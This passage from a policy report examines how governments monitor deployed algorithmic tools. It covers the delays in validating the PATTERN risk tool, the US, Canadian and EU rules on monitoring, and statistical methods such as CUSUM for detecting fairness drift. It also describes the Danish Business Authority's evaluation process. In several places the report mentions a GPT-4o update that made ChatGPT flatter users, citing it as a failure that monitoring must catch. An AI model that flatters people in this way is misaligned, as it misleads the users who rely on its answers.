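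The next group, from fiscal 2020, will include the first people whom prisons scored before release. Its results will be hard to interpret, because the pandemic affected who left prison early, and both the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have affected whom the police arrested. Fiscal 2023 is the first full year of releases under the 2022 thresholds. Its three-year follow-up ended in September 2026. If the analysis takes as long as it did for fiscal 2019, the report will appear in August 2028, more than six years after the thresholds changed.

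The three-year outcome accounts for only part of this delay. Collecting the data, analysing them and publishing the report took another 23 months, which more staff or a simpler report could presumably shorten. The reviewers got similar results when they repeated their tests of differential prediction with one-year and two-year outcomes, so a short bulletin based on one-year rearrests could have given much the same warning two years earlier. The bulletin would be slightly less accurate, since the men's general instrument has an AUC of .750 at one year and .775 at three. Finding the scoring errors of 2020 required only a comparison of records, code and score sheets, with no outcome data.

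The reviews have also become less frequent:

| Published | Releases covered | Months since the previous review |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None, as the reviewers postponed validation | |
| December 2021 | Fiscal 2014 to 2017 | 11 |
| March 2023 | Fiscal 2018 | 15 |
| August 2024 | Fiscal 2019 | 17 |

The August 2024 review of PATTERN stated that another would follow in 2025. In January 2026, GAO still listed the 2024 review as the most recent, yet concluded that the department had validated PATTERN "on an annual basis" as the law requires. That conclusion is generous, because no review came out in 2022 and, by GAO's account, none came out in 2025. The Bureau has been far more punctual in reassessing prisoners, giving 99.6% of them their first risk reassessment within a year.

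Outside pressure to review PATTERN every year may now be weaker, because a separate duty to report to Congress each year on the whole First Step Act expired in 2025. GAO has asked Congress to consider extending that duty. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to monitor compliance with the Act, but the office's listed duties mainly concern time credits and programmes. The yearly review of PATTERN is the Attorney General's responsibility.

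### The critics and the department's reply

In September 2022 the department held two meetings with outside experts and advocates, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Sentencing Project and the federal public defenders. Participants urged it to consider defining recidivism by convictions instead of arrests, to be more open about the tool, and to add more items that prisoners can change. They also suggested letting offences count for less over time, and asked whether the tool needs several items for misconduct in prison.

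Their main objection is to the outcome PATTERN predicts, which counts an arrest that doesn't lead to a conviction the same as one that does. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person did. If the police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, the tool learns to predict some of those arrests and reports them as risk.

The National Institute of Justice calls differential prediction its leading concern about PATTERN, but it also makes three points in the department's defence. Groups can differ in their average risk without the tool being biased. Some definitions of fairness conflict when base rates differ, so no tool can satisfy them all. PATTERN also has to work for five racial and ethnic groups, while most research has compared only two.

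The definitions of fairness do conflict, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because PATTERN has neither equal calibration nor equal error rates and could improve on one without running into the conflict.

The point about five groups is stronger. Equal calibration would lower general scores for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners but raise them for Native American prisoners, some of whom could then no longer use their credits. The most direct method would be to adjust scores by race, which would presumably face a constitutional challenge. The alternative is to find better items or a better outcome to predict, which takes time. The law requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", but sets no deadline and no limit on their size. The department can therefore report a larger gap than the year before and keep using the tool.

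In September 2023 the Bureau announced that it would work with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction. This may help if the score's points are refitted to convictions, so that items which mainly predict arrests that don't lead to conviction count for less. Changing the outcome without refitting the points could make the present score look more biased. Suppose that, at a given score, 50% of white men and 43% of Black men are rearrested. If 80% of the white men's rearrests and 70% of the Black men's lead to a conviction, the reconviction rates are 40% and 30%, and the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 10.

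Convictions also come later than arrests, so using them would lengthen the label delay unless the department shortened the follow-up period. In August 2024 the institute did not know when the data would be available, and in January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the researchers could collect and use the data.

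## What governments require after deployment

The First Step Act requires one department to check one tool every year. General rules on government AI must cover thousands of tools, from translation software to face search. The current rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union require monitoring but set no fixed interval for it. Agencies or vendors mostly decide how often to check, what to measure, and how bad a result must be before anyone acts.

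The US did briefly have a yearly minimum. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), a memo known as M-24-10. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which applies to AI it defines as "high-impact".

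Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The Treasury Board, which oversees government administration, amended it in June 2025. The EU's AI Act divides responsibilities between a system's provider, who develops it or puts it on the market, and its deployer, who uses it. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

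| | US, 2024 (M-24-10) | US, since 2025 (M-25-21) | Canada | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | The agency, with a reviewer who did not build or run the tool | The agency | The department | The provider, with information from the deployer, who also watches the tool in use |
| What they check | Loss of function, effects on rights and safety, discrimination | Performance, security, privacy, civil rights and liberties | Unintended outcomes, compliance with the law | Performance, continued compliance with the Act |
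| How often | Continuously, with a human review at least once a year | Periodically, on the agency's own schedule | On the department's own schedule | Throughout the system's life, as the provider's plan sets out |
| What triggers reassessment | A significant modification | A significant modification | A change in functionality or scope | A substantial modification, or outdated facts in the deployer's rights assessment |
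| What happens on failure | Reduce the risk or stop using the tool | Reduce the risk or stop using the tool | Whatever measures the Treasury Board chooses | Correct, withdraw or disable the system, report serious incidents, possible fines |

### The yearly review that never fell due

M-24-10 covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to monitor these tools for deterioration. They also had to review each tool and retest it under real conditions at least once a year and after any significant modification. If a tool affected rights, the agency had to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and keep monitoring for discrimination that later changes to the system, its data or its setting might cause. An agency that could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level had to stop using the tool.

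Detecting the kind of drift that Davis and colleagues found in the veterans' surgical models would take roughly a yearly test by group. But agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, so most of the first yearly reviews would have been due in late 2025. OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April 2025, before any agency had to complete a full cycle.

Many agencies had not been ready for the first deadline either. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, by the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, reports that OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses. Those were probably more than half of the uses the memo covered. Agencies said they were struggling with independent evaluations, impact assessments and mitigating new risks. The American experience shows that these duties were hard to meet, but not whether a yearly review would have found any problems.

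M-25-21 kept much of the earlier structure, including tests before launch, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and appeals. Monitoring must be able to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment" and changes in its data or use, which covers most causes of drift. The new memo dropped the yearly minimum for reassessment, the repeat test under real conditions and the explicit comparison of demographic groups. Each agency now sets its own reassessment schedule in the tool's impact assessment, and has to test and review the tool only "where feasible". Agencies must still look for breaches of civil rights law, which is hard to do without comparing groups, but the memo does not require that comparison.

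*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a review of the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment, with each agency deciding how often and how thoroughly to reassess. That is broadly right, although the new memo still uses the term "ongoing monitoring" for the duty. The standards for waivers barely differ between the two memos, although Langevin considers the new one more permissive. Under both, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

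Under M-25-21, a pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and, when possible, people can opt in or out. The agency then applies the practices only where practicable. Amsterdam's Smart Check ran live for only a few months, so a federal agency could plausibly have classed a similar system as a pilot. During those months, its apparent bias reversed, and the people it wrongly flagged faced real investigations.

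### Which tools the rules cover

The monitoring duty in M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. It lists uses that are presumed to qualify when they meet this test, including risk scores for bail and recidivism, face matching by police, medical risk assessment and the detection of benefit fraud. Most of the tools in the earlier cases would be on that list if US federal agencies ran them.

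An agency can still decide that a tool on the list is not a principal basis for any decision. OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 shows 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then judged were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that many agencies gave this reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the test is hard to apply because these systems usually inform a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

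In Smart Check, for example, city staff made the final decisions, so the model was hardly the principal basis for refusing anyone benefits, but it largely determined whom the city investigated. An agency could therefore answer the question either way, depending on which decision it considered.

Canada's directive comes closer to Friedler's test. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, so it still applies when an official is involved. A questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, places each system at one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects (level I) to permanent ones (level IV). Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. The duty to monitor outcomes applies at every level, but the levels do not set how often to monitor.

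The US is still changing which uses of AI count as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person makes the actual decision, but the cases of Kentucky and Allegheny County show how much a score can influence people who are free to ignore it.

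### What counts as a change

Both American memos require a reassessment after a "significant modification". M-25-21 defines this as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which people use it, that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The British police chiefs' return to a lower threshold for face searches would presumably qualify, because it quadrupled the share of searches that returned a possible match. Vanderbilt's decision to run its suicide model on a much broader population presumably would too.

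This definition is partly circular, because an agency often cannot know whether a change has made its old tests misleading until it tests again. In April 2025 OpenAI expected its update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and an agency applying the definition in good faith could have expected the same and skipped the reassessment. Canada's trigger is simpler, since a department must update its impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, whether or not it expects the change to matter.

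None of these triggers is good at catching drift that nobody caused deliberately. PATTERN's gap between Black and white men grew while the tool and its purpose stayed the same, and Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits without anyone announcing it. Only scheduled monitoring would find such drift, so the interval between checks matters.

The EU's "substantial modification" is narrower in one respect. It covers only changes to the system, so a shift in the caseload would not count. The change must come after the system goes on the market, must not have been planned for in the provider's original assessment, and must either affect compliance with the Act or alter the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If an agency makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties.

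The Act partly fills this gap by placing a duty on deployers. Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must assess their effect on fundamental rights, recording who is likely to be affected, how long and how often it will use the system, what harms it expects and how people will oversee it. If it considers that any of this has changed, it must update the assessment. Such changes would include a new population, and perhaps staff no longer checking the output. But the duty to update arises only once the public body has noticed the change.

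### Approving updates in advance

If every update requires a new assessment, a vendor may put off repairing a model that has drifted. US law has addressed this problem for medical devices since December 2022 by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

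The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes a three-part plan for changes to AI. First, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. Second, it sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and the process for releasing the update and informing users. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters, since each change had looked beneficial on its own.

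A change control plan could have covered the new threshold in the London mammography trial. It could have specified how many cases to collect before adjusting the threshold, the range of permitted settings, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity in each age and ethnic group. The adjustment would have been just as quick, and the criteria for acceptable performance would have been set before anyone saw the results.

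A plan of this kind could also have helped with the veterans' pneumonia model, whose updates worked better for men than for women. A protocol could require each new version to pass separately for men and women. But because there are few complications among women in any quarter, a strict test would often be inconclusive, and the manufacturer would have to specify in advance what to do in that case.

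Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after launch do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This makes planned maintenance easier, but it also gives providers a reason to describe the planned changes as broadly as a regulator will allow. The FDA guards against this by asking for changes specific enough to test. Its approach works less well for a general-purpose language model, because the vendor may change many abilities at once and cannot list every use.

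### Duties that depend on the vendor

Agencies buy many of their tools, and they can monitor those tools only as far as the contract allows. A companion memo from April 2025, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires contracts to let the agency monitor and evaluate a tool regularly, for example quarterly or twice a year. For independent tests, the agency must use its own data, which must be kept from the vendor and be as similar as possible to real cases. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for these tests.

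These terms would help with the limits that many language model vendors place on benchmarking, described earlier. The memo is weaker on silent updates. Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. They are also "encouraged" to require that a new version meet performance standards before its release, or that the vendor restore the old one if it fails. The 2024 memo that M-25-22 replaced went further. It told officials to require contractors to give notice and get the agency's acceptance before adding new AI features, according to *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

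Neither wording clearly covers everything that can alter a hosted model's answers. A new system prompt, a weaker filter or a lower-precision numerical format is not obviously a "feature", so an agency would have to name these changes in its own contract. M-25-22 applies to contracts solicited from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts only when the agency renews or extends them, so some vendors will owe these limited duties later than others.

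A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), carries out an executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break these principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract. Agencies had to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

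Once an agency has bought a system, the memo relies mainly on those user reports and sets no schedule for tests. Reports can quickly expose an obvious fault, as they did when ChatGPT began flattering people. But each user sees only their own conversations, so nobody would notice from the answers they get that a benefits chatbot gives worse advice in one language than in another. The memo suggests that agencies ask vendors for their system prompts and filters, but lets each agency decide whether to do so. That information would have been relevant to both of Grok's failures in 2025.

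In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both points. The bias evaluations an agency may request are the vendor's own, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they next extend them. Agencies can still run their own tests under M-25-22, so the policy creates a risk that they will rely on vendors' evaluations but does not force them to.

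### Who finds out about a failure

The British data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face search about 14 months after the police did. The AI Act would make such a delay harder to justify in the EU. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

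A "serious incident" includes death, serious injury, major damage and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a higher error rate for one group may not qualify until it has led to such a breach. If the police had found a disparity in laboratory tests but known of no wrongful arrest, they could have argued that no incident had occurred. Any obligation to report the disparity would then have come mainly from the deployer's broader duty to report risks.

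Public bodies may also face lighter penalties than companies. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and how much.

M-25-21 places no comparable duty on agencies to tell an outside body when monitoring finds harm. Agencies must report waivers and stop using high-impact tools that don't comply, but they largely judge compliance themselves. The memo also explicitly creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by a tool would have to rely on other laws or the agency's own appeals process.

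### What agencies have shown so far

The clearest public evidence comes from the inventories that US agencies publish each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a question about whether there is a process for ongoing monitoring, which agencies answer by choosing from a list. They do not have to give the date of the last check, its results or the groups they compared. They must answer the question only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory, so the public list would not include its use of Grok.

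An unofficial database built from OMB's file, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 3,611 uses across 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. The answers on monitoring are:

| Ongoing monitoring | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 40 |
| In progress | 87 |
| Not stated | 318 |

Tools still in development or in a pilot did not have to answer, so most of the blanks do not show a failure to monitor. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses, but only 90 were in full deployment when it updated its inventory in April 2026. The 127 uses with an answer are more informative, and fewer than a third of them had monitoring in place.

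Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact tools into line with M-25-21 or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed tools, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

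The deadline had less effect at other agencies. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The Energy Department relabelled two high-impact tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system, which exempted all three from the rules. Some of these changes may be correct, since one of the Energy Department's tools was Microsoft's office assistant. But relabelling is also the easiest way to comply, and the inventories don't give enough detail to distinguish corrections from attempts to avoid the rules.

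Several of the agencies whose tools matter most had posted no update when FedScoop published its article. These included the Justice Department, which is responsible for PATTERN, and the Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year.

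Few agencies have disclosed any waivers. Most of the roughly 20 compliance plans published by autumn 2025 described a procedure for granting them, but FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found none that reported using it. After the April deadline, FedScoop identified one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the Energy Department did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers when they can delay, relabel a tool or leave a field blank instead.

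Some agencies report few or no high-impact uses of AI, and these counts also deserve scrutiny. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses of AI and classed two as high-impact. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general told it in September 2026 to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agencies supplied all of these figures themselves. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are unsure what to report, and that some uses lack the identifiers needed to follow them from year to year. The missing identifiers make it hard to detect drift from the inventories.

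### Fixed duties or local judgement

Officials who favour lighter rules argue that the requirements are a real burden and that delay also does harm. In a statement from the White House (2025), Lynne Parker, a senior science adviser, said the new memos would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. If a tool would do better than the process it replaces, the people waiting for it are worse off while an agency completes the paperwork. In Amsterdam, caseworkers continued screening after the city dropped its model, and they were biased too.

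Agencies are also short of staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, attributes that judgement to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. An agency without enough staff to check a tool's daily output will struggle to find independent reviewers for it, and reviewing every tool on the same schedule would waste some of their time. A document classifier that hasn't changed may need little attention, but a yearly review would have missed ChatGPT's brief period of flattering responses.

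Agencies can also meet fixed duties on paper without catching problems. For example, an agency can truthfully answer the inventory's question about monitoring by saying it has a process, even while a fairness gap grows. Congress's audit office also counted PATTERN's reviews as annual even though they were late.

Local discretion has a different weakness. Langevin argues that agencies will end up with safeguards that reflect their resources rather than the risks they run. Homeland Security has a central review structure and its own risk framework. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small federal criminal justice agency, was still developing its procedures, though the people it supervises have as much at stake as anyone Homeland Security assesses. Langevin accepts that agencies should judge risks in their own fields, but wants them to use a consistent procedure. *The OMB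 Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) makes a related case for "intermediate instruments", governance tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures that staff can follow.

Compliance has been weak under both administrations, and lighter rules did not make it complete. A 2023 study that Langevin cites found that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40% of the actions that key federal AI rules required, and that nearly half had published no inventory despite using machine learning. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that many of the practices due in April 2026 dated from March 2024, so agencies had had two years to prepare.

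There is a stronger case for setting minimum rules on how agencies review a system than on how often they do it. PATTERN's reviews ran late, but its scoring errors were still found and made public because outside reviewers examined the tool and the results had to be published. A rule could require an agency to name its measures, its schedule and an independent reviewer before launch, and to publish the results with the date of each check. This would take little more work than the impact assessment agencies already have to write, and the public could see when an agency missed a review, even if the agency had set its own schedule.

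None of the general rules sets a numerical threshold, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between groups. This is reasonable, because a single figure for welfare, policing and medicine would be arbitrary. But M-25-21 and the Canadian directive do not require agencies to choose their own thresholds either. If a manufacturer wants its updates approved in advance, the FDA does expect it to specify, before the results are known, how well a new version must perform.

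## How often to check, what to measure and when to reassess

The general rules leave agencies to choose their own schedules and limits, with little settled guidance. Rao and colleagues held workshops and reviewed 87 papers for NIST, and found that how often to monitor was still an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted to know how to set a baseline and how far results could move from it before someone had to act. Some did not know what their organisation planned to do if monitoring found a problem.

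The NIST report is mainly about generative AI, but older kinds of model have the same problem. In 2022 Davis and colleagues found that hospitals lacked general guidance on how often to measure a model's performance and how many cases to use. They also lacked guidance on whether to pause a tool if it became less fair.

An agency has to use judgment, not a formula, to decide how much unfairness is acceptable. Once it has decided on the smallest change it would want to know about, it can calculate roughly how long it will take to detect a change of that size.

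### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10% of the people without the outcome in each of two groups, and the rate then rises in one of them. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level). The number of people without the outcome that it needs in each group is about

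n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level.

| Rate in one group rises from 10% to | People needed in each group | Time at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14,750 | 4 years |
| 13% | 1,770 | 6 months |
| 15% | 680 | Just over 2 months |
| 20% | 200 | Under a month |

To detect a change half as large, an agency needs about four times as many people in its sample, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Most agencies therefore can't keep a promise to detect any change, however small.

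The size of the smaller group usually determines how long it takes to collect enough cases. If that group supplies only 60 people a month, the agency will need two and a half years to collect 1,770. A very large comparison group reduces the number needed from the small group to about 990, but that is still more than 16 months of cases. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their monitoring. Small councils that use the same tool could do the same, but pooling can hide a fault that affects only one office.

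Testing every month does not solve the problem. With 300 people in each group, a single month's test would detect a rise to 13% only about a fifth of the time. False alarms also accumulate, as they do with daily tests of a language model. The chance of at least one in 12 independent monthly tests is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The agency could bring that back to about 5% a year by using a significance level of 0.4% for each test, but each test would then detect the rise only about 4% of the time.

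Waiting six months for a bigger sample can make a recent rise harder to detect. If the rate rises halfway through the period, averaging three normal months with three bad ones leaves a gap of only 1.5 percentage points, and the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about 30%.

### Adding up small excesses

Factories faced the same difficulty when they inspected goods on a production line. In *Continuous inspection schemes* (1954), the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one period to the next:

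S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, such as this month's gap in false positive rates, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S starts at zero and rises whenever x_t is larger than k. It cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset a later deterioration. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h.

In this example, k is 1.5 percentage points and h is 5:

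| Month | Gap | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 − 1 − 1.5, which is below zero | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 + 3 − 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.0 + 1 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.5 + 4 − 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

With 300 people in each group, the gap in a single month would have to reach about 4.8 points to be statistically significant, so none of these months would have caused concern by itself.

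Analysts usually set k at half the smallest change that matters, here 3 points. A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With these settings, an unchanged tool would trigger a false alarm about once every five years, and a rise to 13% would trigger an alarm after about four months on average. To detect a gap in the opposite direction as well, the agency needs a second total, which doubles the frequency of false alarms. Separate monthly tests at the 5% level would take about five months on average to detect the same rise and would produce a false alarm every 20 months on average. CUSUM's advantage is modest here but grows when the change is small compared with the monthly noise.

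Researchers have only recently applied CUSUM to fairness. Roy and colleagues ran it on gaps between groups of patients and reported the time between false alarms and the delay before a real one. They call this an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor gaps in selection rates, with k set at 11 points (a common research limit of 10, plus 1 for slack) and h at 10. With these settings, a steady gap of 13 points would set off the alarm in the sixth period, and a steady gap of 21 points would do so in the second.

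A gap that grew from zero to 9 points would never set off the monitor, because Narla measures the excess over a general limit and not over the tool's own baseline. That suits an agency that has promised to stay under 10 points, but one that wants to detect drift should first subtract the gap at launch. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated shifts, so it is not yet clear how well it would work on real cases with late or mistaken outcomes.

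Other methods are designed for continual checking. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach behind the e-values described earlier for language models to fairness, so an agency can check as often as it likes without extra false alarms.

The method can also use data that an agency collected for another purpose, such as the results of investigations that focused on high-scoring applicants. For this to work, the agency has to know how likely each person was to be selected, and it still learns nothing about people it would never investigate.

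*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that update their estimate after every decision, with a margin of error. Some margins are valid only at a time chosen in advance, while others are valid at all times simultaneously. An official who watches a live dashboard and reacts when a line crosses a limit needs the second kind, which is wider. *FairMon* (2026), for example, displays gaps in true and false positive rates over time, using the COMPAS data. Such a display makes trends easier to see, but someone still has to decide in advance which ones matter.

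### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

An agency can count flags, overrides, complaints and missing data long before it knows which flags were right. A sepsis alert in US hospitals shows that such counts can be useful but hard to interpret.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used commercial tool that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports counts of the alerts there and in three other health systems.

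| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. A week after the first case, the number of alerts was still slightly lower than before, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise, so anyone tracking only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later.

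A CUSUM on the weekly share, with k at 10% and h at 5 points, would have stayed at zero until the pandemic and signalled in the second week after the first case, up to a week before Michigan paused the alerts. However, the settings were chosen with hindsight, and the figures combine data from 24 hospitals. Michigan's nurses noticed the problem without this calculation, which supports Davis and colleagues' point that users may spot a failing tool before monitoring does.

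Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and the surge does not prove that it had. Citing a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, they raise the possibility that a change in the patients had made the model worse. But hospitals had also cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a model that was working well would have flagged a larger share of them. More than a quarter of the Covid-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

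Pausing the alerts could be reasonable in either case. Even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses, and many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections, not a virus. But Michigan could not tell from the count whether to recalibrate the model, raise the threshold or find more staff. The count also could not show how many patients with sepsis missed a useful warning during the pause.

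Other early signals have similar limits:

| Signal | Case where it was or could have been useful | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, zeros and the mix of cases | Allegheny's faulty database queries | Whether the predictions are now wrong |
| Share of each group flagged | The rise in investigations in Amsterdam | Whether the extra flags are right |
| Overrides | Kentucky judges' return to old habits | Whether the official or the tool was right |
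| Complaints | ChatGPT's flattery | Differences that no single user can see |

Complaints are an especially poor measure of fairness. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. Others never complain because they do not know they can or it takes too much effort. If one group is less likely to complain, a tool could treat that group worse than others and still receive fewer complaints from it.

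Steady signals do not prove that a tool is working either, as the veterans' CAN score showed. An agency can learn about accuracy sooner by having staff decide a small sample of recent cases for themselves.

### How the Danish Business Authority does it

The Danish Business Authority, which registers and regulates companies, has based its evaluations on samples of this kind. Nagbøl and Müller (2020) developed the procedure with the authority, tested it on nine of its machine learning models and describe it in *X-RAI*. The authority already required the procedure for every model built by its own machine learning lab. The models support officials' decisions but do not make them.

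Before a model goes live, staff write an evaluation plan. In it, they list the participants and set the date of the first evaluation meeting, which should be as early as possible because complex models can behave unpredictably on new cases. They also set out how often to meet after that and whether busy periods will affect the meetings. There is no standard interval, so a model that handles annual filings, for example, could have a different timetable from one in daily use.

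The plan then sets out what evidence staff will use. They can use logged data, or they can have experts classify cases and compare the experts' answers with the model's. They have to decide how many cases they need and who will classify them, and estimate how much time and money this will take. They also have to set criteria for success and failure as percentages, and specify when they should retrain the model or mute it.

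The caseworkers who would otherwise do the model's job judge its classifications. Before each meeting, the specialist responsible for the model records the caseworkers' findings on a form that also covers whether performance has changed since the last evaluation, whether the agency still needs the model, and whether new legislation will affect it. At the meeting, caseworkers, data scientists and others decide whether to keep the model running, retrain it or shut it down.

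It also includes questions about the history of the threshold and the reason for any change. If British police had published answers to those questions, outsiders would not have had to infer the face search threshold from laboratory results.

With this procedure, the agency gets evidence without waiting years for outcomes, and people who understand the work have a say in whether the model stays in use. But caseworkers' judgements can be wrong, and in Amsterdam the caseworkers were biased too. Caseworkers may also agree with the model's classification because they have already seen it, so it would be safer to hide it until they have recorded their own.

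The 2020 forms cover fairness only briefly. The question about suspected bias, for instance against a gender or an industry, is on the retraining form. Staff fill in that form after deciding that a model needs work, so they might never answer the question for a model with good overall results. An agency whose tools affect individuals should compare results across groups at every evaluation.

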